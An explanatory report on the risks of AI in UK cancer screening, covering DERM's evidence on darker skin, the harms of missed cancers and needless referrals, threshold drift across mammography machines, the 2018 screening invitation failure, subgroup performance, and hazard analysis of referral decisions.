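NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review every patient with black or brown skin throughout the three years. These are types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 for the palest skin to 6 for the darkest. NHS England says DERM's performance on these patients has been similar so far, but there are too few cancers among them to be sure.

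Skin Analytics says only 0.5% of British skin cancers are diagnosed in Black and Asian patients. At that rate, the 9,643 cancers in its surveillance data would include about 48. If DERM caught 46 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. Cancer is so rare in this group that DERM's negative predictive value could be high even if it missed many of the cancers.

The 2023 study provided even less evidence, with only one cancer among the 94 lesions on skin of types 5 and 6 that had a final diagnosis. DERM flagged that cancer, along with two pre-cancers. But it cleared only 39 of 88 benign lesions (44%), while the results for all patients suggest it should have cleared about 65%. The sample is small and comes from old versions of DERM, and the shortfall points to needless referrals rather than missed cancers. Still, it is a reason to doubt that DERM works equally well on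 all skin.

The exception for patients with darker skin adds little work, since Skin Analytics says it affects about 2% to 4% of patients. The company's platform can send them to a clinician automatically, but only if somebody has recorded their skin type. In Birmingham, staff left this blank for 63% of the lesions assessed by the older version and 35% of those assessed by the newer one. Skin Analytics also tells hospitals that NICE's safeguards are guidance, which they can consider locally. The second read is an unproven precaution, because little is known about how well the existing pathways work for patients with darker skin either. The government evaluation asked for data on this.

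### The rollout in South East England

In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that its skin cancer AI, DERM, would go live at all 18 hospital trusts in NHS England's South East region, which serve 9 million people. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 English trusts were already using it. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, though the same announcement also gives the figure as up to 40%. The company estimates that this would free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

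The results from North West England are a reason for caution about those figures. DERM could not analyse the images in 208 of the 1,230 referrals there, and only 22% of lesions were discharged before a face-to-face appointment. DERM would probably discharge more patients if used autonomously, because that hospital used a second read, which kept some patients in the pathway.

The rollout will last three years, until about autumn 2029. NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028, and NICE will then decide whether the NHS should use DERM routinely. It advised hospitals to allow for a change in its recommendation when they negotiate contract lengths.

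## The harm done by a missed cancer and by a needless referral

The earlier thresholds are based on a missed cancer being about 100 times as bad as a needless referral. That ratio averages over very different outcomes. Some women die because a cancer was missed, while other missed cancers would never have caused any trouble. Most needless referrals lead to a few weeks of worry, but some lead women to give up screening.

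### What follows a wrong clearance

A woman whose cancer the software misses gets the usual letter reporting a normal result, and she may not learn of the mistake for a long time. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) reports 260 interval cancers among 55,010 women at one British site. Doctors diagnosed half of these cancers in the third year after the screen. Reviewers could see signs of 28 invasive interval cancers on the earlier mammograms, and these were diagnosed fairly evenly over the three years.

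*Benefits and harms of mammography screening* says that a normal result might also lead a woman to ignore a lump, but that this probably doesn't delay care in practice.

Interval cancers are more advanced than those found at screening:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Median diameter | 14 mm | 21.5 mm |
| Grade 3, the most aggressive | 15.3% | 31.2% |
| Spread to lymph nodes (invasive cancers only) | 16.3% | 36.4% |

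Treatment is also heavier when screening does not find the cancer. Among Swedish women in their sixties, the odds of breast-conserving surgery were about twice as high if screening had found the cancer, and the odds of chemotherapy were about a third lower, according to *Age-specific differences in breast cancer treatment between screen-detected and non-screen-detected breast cancers*.

These comparisons exaggerate the harm done by a missed cancer. Fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between screens, so the interval group contains more of them, and many were not visible at the previous screen. The same problem affects the two- to threefold higher death rate for interval cancers that *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials* cites from earlier research.

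### How much a delay affects survival

The closest thing to a test of missing one screening round comes from Stockholm, which screens women about every two years. *Screen-Detected Breast Cancer Outcomes by Mammography Participation in Immediate Past Screening* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,602 women whose invasive cancer was found at screening, 1,482 of whom had skipped the previous round. Those who had skipped it were more likely to have a tumour at least 20 mm across than those who had attended (33.0% against 23.3%), and less likely to have avoided death from breast cancer over 20 years (85.7% against 89.4%).

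Women who skip screening differ from those who attend, for instance in income. But women who had skipped only the round before last had no more advanced cancers than regular attenders, which suggests that the delay itself caused the harm. After adjustment for income and similar factors, women who had skipped the latest round had a 33% higher risk of dying of breast cancer. Most of that difference disappeared after further adjustment for the state of the tumour.

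The average survival gap of 3.7 percentage points reflects a larger effect on fewer women. Across Stockholm's screening population, women who had skipped a round had 7.35 cancers per 1,000 screens at the next one, against 5.59 for those who had attended. So perhaps a quarter of their cancers would have been found earlier if they had attended. If the whole gap came from the women with those cancers, the delay lowered their 20-year survival by about 15 percentage points.

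This is a rough estimate and could be wrong in either direction. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier lengthens the figure even if the woman dies no later. But the study left out women whose cancers caused symptoms before the next screen, and they may have lost more.

More precise figures exist for a different delay, the wait between diagnosis and treatment. Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, pooled earlier studies and found these increases in the risk of dying of breast cancer:

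| Delay in treatment | Increase in risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20% | 6% to 36% |
| 8 weeks | 43% | 11% to 84% |
| 12 weeks | 71% | 18% to 149% |

The table rests on less evidence than it appears to, because three of its five patient groups are the same 3,368 women, analysed for different treatments. *Delays in Initiating Anti-Cancer Therapy for Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reports that an earlier review of seven cancers found only 6% to 8% more deaths for each four-week delay in surgery.

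These figures also can't be extrapolated to a missed cancer. Over three years, or 39 four-week periods, a 20% increase per period would multiply the risk by more than 1,200, which is clearly not how a tumour just visible on a mammogram behaves.

### Tumour growth and the time between screens

How much a woman loses depends on how fast her tumour grows and how long she waits. Suppose that software clears a 10 mm tumour. If its volume doubles at a steady rate, its diameter doubles after every three doublings of volume:

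| Volume doubles every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 mm | 63 mm | 160 mm |
| 6 months | 16 mm | 25 mm | 40 mm |
| 2 years | 11 mm | 13 mm | 14 mm |

The slowest tumour barely changes before the next screen, so missing it may do no harm. The woman with the fastest tumour would probably feel it within a year or so, so the screening interval matters little to her. The interval matters most for the woman with the middle tumour, which would be 25 mm at the next screen if she returned after two years and 40 mm after three. Real tumours don't grow this regularly, but the same missed cancer is still likely to do more harm in England, which screens every three years, than in countries that screen every year or two.

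Studies disagree about whether cancers that readers overlooked are deadlier than cancers that were invisible on the mammogram. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in Norway, which screens every two years. A panel of radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 788 women with interval cancers. The overlooked cancers were less aggressive, with 35.9% at grade 3 compared with 46.7% of the invisible ones. The two groups of women had similar death rates, but only 39 women in the study had died of breast cancer, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

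*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, an older Welsh study, found that 55% of women with overlooked interval cancers were alive ten years after diagnosis, compared with 77.5% of those whose cancers had been invisible at screening. Wales screens every three years, which gives an overlooked tumour longer to grow, and the women were screened around 2000, when treatment was less effective. The Norwegian result is a better guide to survival with modern treatment, but it may understate the harm where women wait three years between screens.

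### What follows a needless referral

The worry caused by a needless referral can outlast the tests and affect whether a woman returns to screening. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports that 81.2% of 13,597 Dutch women returned after a needless referral, or 91.3% including those who had follow-up mammograms at a hospital. The odds of returning were about half as high for women who had a biopsy or another invasive test as for those who only had more images. The odds were also lower for women whose needless referral came at their first screen. Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result*, found that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna came back.

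Staying away from screening is riskier for women who have had a false alarm than for most. *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* combines data from three countries. Within ten years, screening found cancer in 5.6% of women with one false alarm, twice the share among women with a normal result. Another 1.8% had an interval cancer, compared with 0.8% of women with a normal result.

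These figures give a rough upper limit on the harm from lost attendance. Of 1,000 Dutch women referred needlessly, about 87 had no later mammogram on record. If about 7.4% of those 87 developed cancer over ten years, about six women might be diagnosed late. If one missed cancer is weighted the same as 100 needless referrals, 1,000 needless referrals equal ten missed cancers, so lost attendance alone could account for more than half of that weight. The true share is probably much smaller, because many of the 87 would have stopped attending anyway.

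Needless referrals also affect women who have cancer, because everyone uses the same clinics. English screening already produces about 67,000 needless referrals a year. If software raised the referral rate from 4% to 5%, clinics would need another 21,500 appointments a year, an increase of a quarter.

If a clinic that can see 100 women a week starts to receive 110 referrals a week, 200 women are waiting after 20 weeks, and each new patient waits two weeks longer than before. Unless staff can tell which referrals are most urgent, women with cancer wait as long as the rest. The figures on treatment delay are more relevant to this wait than to a missed cancer, because it lasts only weeks.

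### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever knowing about them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The biopsy correctly shows cancer, so this is different from a false alarm, but the woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Doctors cannot tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so they treat nearly all the cancers that screening finds.

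Researchers estimate overdiagnosis by following women invited to screening and similar women who were not. Screening finds cancers earlier, but over enough years the uninvited group should have as many diagnoses. Any lasting excess in the invited group consists of cancers that would never have been diagnosed without screening. A British panel led by Michael Marmot used this approach in 2012, and the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) summarises its results. Inviting 235 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents one death from breast cancer, and about three women are treated for a cancer that would not have threatened them. Overdiagnosis accounted for about 19% of the cancers diagnosed during the years of screening.

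All of these numbers are disputed. Critics say the trials are too old, and that early detection may now save fewer lives because treatment has improved. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) gives published estimates of overdiagnosis ranging from 1% to 54% of the cancers found at screening.

Freeman and colleagues also explain how AI could make the problem worse. Tiny calcium deposits in the breast, called calcifications, often accompany low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the cancers most likely to be harmless. Software that is especially good at spotting calcifications would find more cancers without necessarily saving more lives. Some evidence suggests that software responds strongly to them. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen,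 Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 mammograms from women who remained free of cancer for up to six years, all of which two AI models had scored in their top 5%. About 70% of the marked areas were calcifications alone.

Finding an extra cancer at screening therefore helps a woman only if earlier treatment changes her outcome. Fewer interval cancers and fewer advanced cancers are better evidence of this benefit than a higher detection rate. In MASAI, screening detected about 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

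If the cancers that software misses were typical of all cancers in screening, Marmot's figure would mean that about a fifth of them were better left unfound. They may not be typical, so the number of missed cancers is a poor measure of harm without their size, grade and spread.

### When one system makes every decision

Two readers protect a patient only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses 20% of cancers and that a woman is referred if either of them flags her scan. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers. If they always miss the same ones, the second reader adds nothing and the joint rate is 20%. For cases in between, let m be the miss rate of each reader and ρ the correlation between their errors:

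share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

Two readers can make correlated errors even if they never see each other's opinions, because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose each reader misses 5% of the easier half of cancers and 35% of the harder half, or 20% overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both readers miss the same 6.25% of cancers, compared with 4% if all cancers were equally hard to see. Studies that count only cancers that at least one reader found cannot measure this correlation, because they leave out the cancers both readers missed.

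A second copy of the same software gives the same answer for the same images, so the two copies' errors have a correlation of 1. The errors of a product from another company may not be independent either. Martiniussen and colleagues also tested their two models on 120 mammograms with cancer. Each model marked the wrong place on only one mammogram, and it was the same one for both. If their errors had been unrelated, the chance of both falling on the same mammogram would have been 1 in 120, though a single case is weak evidence.

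Correlation has the opposite effect when software clears cases before anyone reads them. A cancer is missed if the software clears it or if both readers miss it. Suppose the readers together miss 12% of cancers and the software clears 2%. If the errors are unrelated, 13.8% are missed in total. If the software clears only cancers that the readers would have missed, the total stays at 12%. The dangerous software errors are therefore the ones the readers would not have made, as with the cancers in Derby and Burton that the software missed and both readers had flagged.

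Human errors also vary from one reader to the next. A radiologist who tends to overlook one kind of tumour affects only the cases they read, and someone else may read a patient's next mammogram. Software with the same weakness would overlook that kind of tumour at every site that used it. It might also clear the same woman again three years later, although her tumour would probably be larger and easier to detect by then.

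Such a fault could be hard to notice locally. If it caused one missed cancer for every 10,000 women screened, England would have 215 more missed cancers a year, but each of the 80 or so screening services would have only two or three. Comparing services would not reveal the fault if they all used the same software, but once somebody found it, one correction would fix it at all of them.

### The English screening failure of 2018

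English breast screening has already had a system-wide error that went unnoticed for years. The software involved used fixed age rules, not AI, to choose which women to invite.

On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer failure had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. He said that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. In *Breast screening error* (2018), written for Cancer Research UK, Hiom objected to misleading statistics. The estimate later fell to no more than 75 deaths (AuntMinnieEurope, *Report details failings behind U.K. breast screening debacle*, 2018).

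The Independent Breast Screening Review found that the software had broadly worked as designed. Since the 1980s it had selected women by calendar year of birth, so the last invitation came in the year a woman turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013 a new national specification said that women should be invited within 36 months of their previous screen "until they reach the age of 71". A woman last invited in the year she turned 68 was now due another screen, but nobody changed the software. The review concluded that the new wording was a mistake, and none of the three organisations responsible could say how the document had been approved.

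Public Health England, which advised ministers, wrote to about 196,000 women. The review divided them as follows:

| Group | Women (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Included by mistake | 74,000 |
| Last invited in the year they turned 68, as the software intended | 117,000 |
| Should have had another invitation under the old rules too | 5,000 |

The 5,000 missed out mainly because staff made errors with two complicated computer systems or because screening rounds had fallen behind schedule. Of the 117,000, about 55,000 had been due for another screen before the specification existed. The review added these 55,000 to the 74,000 and concluded that Public Health England had wrongly told 129,000 women that they might have missed a screen.

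The review says "there was no incident" for the remaining 62,000 women if the specification never changed the policy, but Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) describes a system failure affecting more than 120,000 women. The review's account is more convincing, because nobody had decided to offer the extra screen. The harm is also uncertain. The University of Oxford team running a trial of screening at older ages points out that using the year of birth only made invitations start and end about six months earlier on average, without changing their number.

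Before a new computer system arrived in 2016, national managers often couldn't see the ages at which women were being invited, so the mismatch lasted. In March 2017 one local service noticed that the software ignored the month of birth and asked the supplier to correct it. The supplier checked and replied that the software was doing what it had been set up to do. Public Health England didn't declare an incident until January 2018.

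In a survey of 2,496 women who had received the letters or were thought to be affected, 14% said they had realised before the announcement that they had not received an invitation, and a quarter of those had raised it with someone. When screening misses a woman's cancer, she has no such clue, because she receives a normal result.

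## Why the system decides wrongly in everyday use

The program behind the 2018 screening failure worked as its makers intended, but a new document had changed what people expected it to do. Similarly, screening AI that separated cancers from normal scans well in testing may decide badly later because the clinic has replaced its scanners, or because some women's images never reach it. It may also have had a weakness from the start that affected too few cancers to noticeably change its average test results.

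### A good test and a bad launch

Kelly and colleagues, a team that included Google researchers, tested the company's software first on old mammograms and then in working clinics. The old mammograms came from five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, the software compared well with the first human reader:

| | Software | First reader |
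|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women referred | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women referred at their first screen | 7.1% | 11.8% |

The researchers also simulated using the software as the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, and each takes about five times as long as an ordinary reading, so total reading time fell by only 32.1%. The number of cancers found rose by at least 17.7% in the simulation, but real arbitrators would have dismissed some of them, so the increase in practice could be smaller.

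The second test ran from November 2023 to February 2024 at 12 sites belonging to two London services. The software scored the mammograms of 9,266 women without affecting their care. The researchers had set a threshold for each service using older mammograms, and after about two weeks they had to raise both:

| Share of women referred | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | 11.3% | 12.3% |
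| First reader in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader in the same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software's target was to refer at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, it only just met this target at the first service, and at the second it still exceeded the first reader's referral rate by more than five points.

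The software still distinguished cancers from normal mammograms as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a breast with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.98 on both the old and new images. But the thresholds no longer suited the scores, partly because the data used to set them were about eight years old and the services had since changed some of their machines. Even in the first test, the software had referred 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective, which widened the gap between them and the software.

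The researchers chose the new thresholds from referral rates, because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A higher threshold always risks missing more cancers. Only 73 women in the London test had a cancer found at screening, too few to measure that risk.

### Changes that people can hardly see

The screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, had met this problem years earlier. Researchers there ran Mia, made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019. With its original threshold, Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women. A threshold set for the local scanners lowered the monthly rate to between 8% and 13%. After the scanners received a software update, Mia's rate rose to between 24% and 39%, while the first human reader's stayed much the same.

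Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) report in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the update had changed the sharpness of the images so little that people could hardly see it. Image readers who don't notice a difference have no reason to warn anyone.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines from the 14 months to February 2024. They found seven models. Each model had between two and seven versions of its operating software in use, and several ways of processing images. One screening unit used processing settings that no other unit had. The X-ray dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting.

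The audit did not test any AI, so it cannot show which of these differences matter. Dose may matter, since *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports that higher X-ray exposure lowered AI's specificity but had no significant effect on radiologists'. A threshold that works at one British unit may therefore be wrong at another, or at the same unit after a routine upgrade.

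### One threshold for several machines

In London and Aberdeen the scores were too high for the threshold, which caused needless referrals. Scores that are too low are more dangerous, especially if nobody reads the cases below the threshold.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found such a case in Switzerland. They ran a product called ProFound AI, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine. They first chose the single threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, which was 23, and then the best one for each machine:

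| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Mammograms flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at that threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

The company had licensed the product for all three machines, and the screening programme did not know about the differences beforehand. A company executive told the researchers that the product's training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the poor results on Philips machines.

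Setting a separate threshold for Philips machines helped, but the software still missed about a quarter of the cancers on them. The true miss rate is probably higher, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the misses on the same mammograms, though with only 33 cancers the estimate is uncertain. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. A programme that cleared cases without a human reading them would use a lower threshold than 23, but it would still have to set that threshold separately for Philips machines.

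Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, produced the same kind of error deliberately. They set the thresholds of three AI products on Swedish mammograms from Philips machines, then used the products with those thresholds on mammograms from GE machines. Depending on the product, they found 13% to 33% fewer cancers and gave 39% to 78% fewer false alarms. A service that monitored only its referral rate could easily mistake the drop in referrals for an improvement.

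The reverse mistake, using GE thresholds on Philips images, detected more cancers but gave two products more than five times as many false alarms. All three products therefore needed a higher threshold for Philips than for GE, but ProFound AI needed a lower one, so no single correction for a make of machine would work for every product.

The choice of women used to set the threshold also affects how many cancers a product finds. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women aged 70 to 74, the products found 2% to 9% fewer cancers in the whole screening population.

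### Women with no result

Sometimes the software produces no score. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this can be. It reports on GEMINI, a later study at the Aberdeen service, where 17,421 women attended screening between February and October 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and a newer version of Mia ran alongside them. If Mia flagged a woman whom the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers looked at her images again.

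This happened with 1,345 women. The senior readers referred 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary reading. The researchers also modelled other ways of using Mia, 17 in all. In the main one, Mia would have replaced the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both cleared a case, and the senior readers would still have checked Mia's extra flags. This would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost no change in referrals, and cut human readings by up to 31%.

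These results cover only 10,889 women because more than a third of those eligible for the study had no AI result. An old coding error made the mammographers' computer sessions time out after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never went to Mia. Mia rejected another 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those remaining, because they fell outside its permitted use. For example, it accepts only mammograms with exactly four standard images.

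Two people still read every mammogram, so the standard of care did not fall when images failed to reach Mia. But the readers saw Mia's result only when it recommended recalling a woman they had cleared. They therefore could not tell a woman Mia had cleared from one whose images it had never received.

Readers found cancer in 10.2 of every 1,000 women affected by the timeout, or about 51 women. An autonomous system that treated every woman without a flag as normal would have sent all of them a normal result.

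A low score is evidence that a woman's risk is well below average. In PRAIM, a large German study, readers found cancer in only 1 in 5,800 of the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. When the score is missing, the best estimate of a woman's risk is still the average for everyone screened, which was about 1 in 98 in Aberdeen. The system must therefore record "no result" as a separate outcome and send the case to the usual two readers, as Kelly and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

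The women affected by the timeout had almost the same cancer rate and the same median age as the rest, but cases that software rejects are less likely to be typical, since many products exclude women with breast implants or extra images. Incompatible equipment can also affect a whole site. In the Swiss study, Blum and colleagues had to leave out 4,256 mammograms because one site's machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023. The software failed to process another 485 for other reasons.

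GEMINI also shows why a known problem with a threshold may go uncorrected. Kheiron advised recalibrating Mia before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it. The researchers instead used thresholds from their earlier work at the same service and paused changes to the scanners during the study. A routine screening service could not pause such changes for years to keep a threshold valid. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. This small increase is in the safer direction and may be due to chance or to a scanner update before the study began.

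### Results in the wrong record

A correct score can still do harm if it ends up in another woman's record. In the London test, a local computer searched the clinic lists, fetched each woman's images, replaced her identity with a code and sent the images to Google's software in the cloud. In routine use, the system would have to return each result and match it to the right name. If two results were swapped, a woman with cancer could get someone else's normal result, and no test of the software's accuracy would reveal the mistake.

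Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening computer system could not yet accept AI results automatically. Eight of the nine services they interviewed relied on paper worksheets to guide each case through reading, and staff considered the worksheets an important check that they were sending out the correct results. Software can't read a worksheet, so services will probably have to go fully digital to use AI, and they will lose this check unless they replace it. They lose another check when the system clears a case without a reader, because nobody is there to notice that the images don't fit the woman's history.

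Someone with access to the system could also cause a wrong decision deliberately, by altering a scan or a stored result.

### Weak spots behind a good average

A product can perform well overall and badly for some of the people it assesses. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, ran software from the Korean company Lunit on 163,449 past examinations from four American hospitals. Lunit helped to pay for the study. These are some of the results for cancers that radiologists had found at screening:

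| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,368 | 73% | 71% to 76% |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 83% | 80% to 85% |
| Non-invasive cancers | 454 | 55% | 50% to 60% |
| Examinations with calcifications | 627 | 66% | 62% to 69% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% | 49% to 76% |
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 67% to 74% |
| White women | 619 | 77% | 73% to 80% |
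| Asian women | 61 | 69% | 57% to 81% |

The software's overall sensitivity of 73% depends on the mix of cancers. A third of these cancers were non-invasive. If only a fifth had been, its sensitivity would have been about 77%. Small groups hardly affect the overall figure. If the software had missed all 51 cancers in extremely dense breasts, its overall sensitivity would have fallen only to 71%.

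In a study by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, Lunit's software found a smaller share of cancers in Black women than in white women at the threshold Lunit sets for its product. Given the number of cancers in each group, the true gap is probably between 1 and 11 percentage points. Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance did not differ significantly by race, which fits the AUCs of 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for white women. However, an AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, while a clinic uses only one. The gap could still be a chance finding, since the study compared many groups, but it is worth testing again.

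Most studies have too few cancers to show whether a system works equally well for different groups of women. Kelly and colleagues found no worrying pattern by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. But among women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They also excluded women who had no follow-up screen, which may have removed some of those whom health services already reach least.

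The companion study by Warren and colleagues, which added human arbitrators, had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups. DERM's accuracy on darker skin is also uncertain because it was measured on too few cancers.

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used a larger British dataset of 306,839 mammograms. With AI as the second reader, results were at least non-inferior to ordinary double reading in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity. This is reassuring about AI working with a human reader, who can find cancers the software misses, but less so about software that clears cases alone. On its own, the software flagged 33.3% to 46.8% of interval cancers, depending on the group, and did best in dense breasts. Lunit's software seemed to do worst in dense breasts, so a weakness in one product may not appear in another, although the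 two studies counted different cancers.

The largest study in everyday use has a similar limit. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 American examinations from before DeepHealth's software was introduced with 208,891 from afterwards. Most of the researchers work for DeepHealth. Radiologists read every examination with the software's help, and a specialist rechecked 8% of them because the software had found them suspicious but the radiologist had not referred the woman.

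Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 women, an increase of 21.6%, and the referral rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Detection increased by 20.4% for Black women, 21.8% for both Hispanic and white women, and 22.7% for women with dense breasts. The similarity between groups is encouraging but partly luck, because the confidence interval for the overall increase ran from 12.9% to 31.0% and must be wider for each group. The study also measured what radiologists found with the software's help, so it cannot show whether the software alone would wrongly clear more cancers in one group than in another.

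False-alarm rates can also differ between groups. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* describes a test on nearly 5,000 cancer-free American women in which the software was more likely to flag Black women and women aged 71 to 80. In the study by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was 7% for both Black and white women, but 12% for women aged 75 or over.

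Breast density, which varies with age and race, also causes some of the differences between groups. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of density, age and race for an experimental network that assessed small patches of mammograms. After they adjusted for density, neither race nor age significantly predicted false alarms. Patches from the densest breasts were about two and a half times as likely to cause a false alarm as those from the least dense. A developer who saw only the gap between races might try to correct for race instead of improving how the network handles dense tissue.

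### Harmless marks and overlooked cancers

Calcifications cause both kinds of error. Martiniussen and colleagues found that they were the most common reason for very high scores in women without cancer. Radiologists can often dismiss calcifications by looking at earlier images. They judged 93% of these high-scoring cases to be clearly normal when they had earlier mammograms, compared with 58% of similar cases when they did not. Mia cannot use earlier images, and in GEMINI over half of the flags that senior readers dismissed were for something that had not changed since the last mammogram.

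Lunit's tomosynthesis software missed 34% of the cancers in examinations with calcifications. It also raised false alarms on 18% of cancer-free examinations with calcifications, compared with 7% of all cancer-free examinations. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error. Tomosynthesis may be part of the cause, because it can make tiny calcifications harder to see.

Software can also flag a woman who has cancer because of something other than the cancer. Google's software marked the tumour itself in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, and in 12% it marked the wrong breast. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists a woman who received the highest score, 10, for something in her right breast when the cancer was in her left. A clinic that examined only the marked area might find no cancer and send her home.

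Software can miss cancers that have obvious signs. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes seven cancers that the product Transpara missed in a set of 9,581 mammograms. All were invasive, and six were spiculated masses (lumps with spiky edges) in women with dense breasts. A spiculated mass is a classic sign of cancer that software usually recognises, and it was the most common feature of the high-scoring cancers that Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed. Three of the seven missed cancers were small and low-grade, so missing them probably does less harm, but another three were 20 mm across.

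Systems also differ in which signs they detect poorly. The experimental network that Woo and colleagues tested recognised 93% of all the patches radiologists had marked, but only 81% of those marked for architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape without a visible lump. Lunit's software found 83% of cancers with this sign, a slightly higher share than for cancers with calcifications or asymmetry.

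Some cancers are missed by both software and radiologists. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviews 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had AI scores from 1 to 7, the range in which the Spanish trial treated mammograms as safe to clear without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists re-examined the images knowing that cancer had appeared later, but still found no sign of it in 12 of the 19. The other seven showed at least a faint sign that a reader might have acted on.

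## Hazard analysis of a referral decision, step by step

A sensitivity figure shows how often software misses a cancer, but not how the mistake reaches a patient or what would stop it. Suppose a product wrongly gives low scores to 2% of cancers. If two radiologists also read every mammogram, they will find many of those cancers. If the service instead clears low-scoring cases without a radiologist reading them, every woman with one of those cancers gets a normal result, so the product is much more dangerous there even though its accuracy is the same.

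Accuracy tests also tend to leave out what happens before images reach the software and after it produces a score. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers seven studies totalling 447,676 examinations. Only one study reported whether the software had failed to process any images, and only one reported whether it had marked the wrong place.

Engineers use hazard analysis to find such dangers. They start with the harm they want to prevent, work out which states of the whole service could lead to it, then look for what causes those states and how to prevent them.

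### Failure modes, guide words and bow ties

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process and lists what could go wrong at each step. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how radiotherapy teams then give each failure three scores: how likely it is, how severe the result would be if nobody noticed, and how hard it is to notice. Multiplying the scores gives a ranking. One line for a referral system might look like this, with illustrative scores out of 10:

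| Step | Failure | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send images to the software | Images never arrive | Woman gets a normal result without a score | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |

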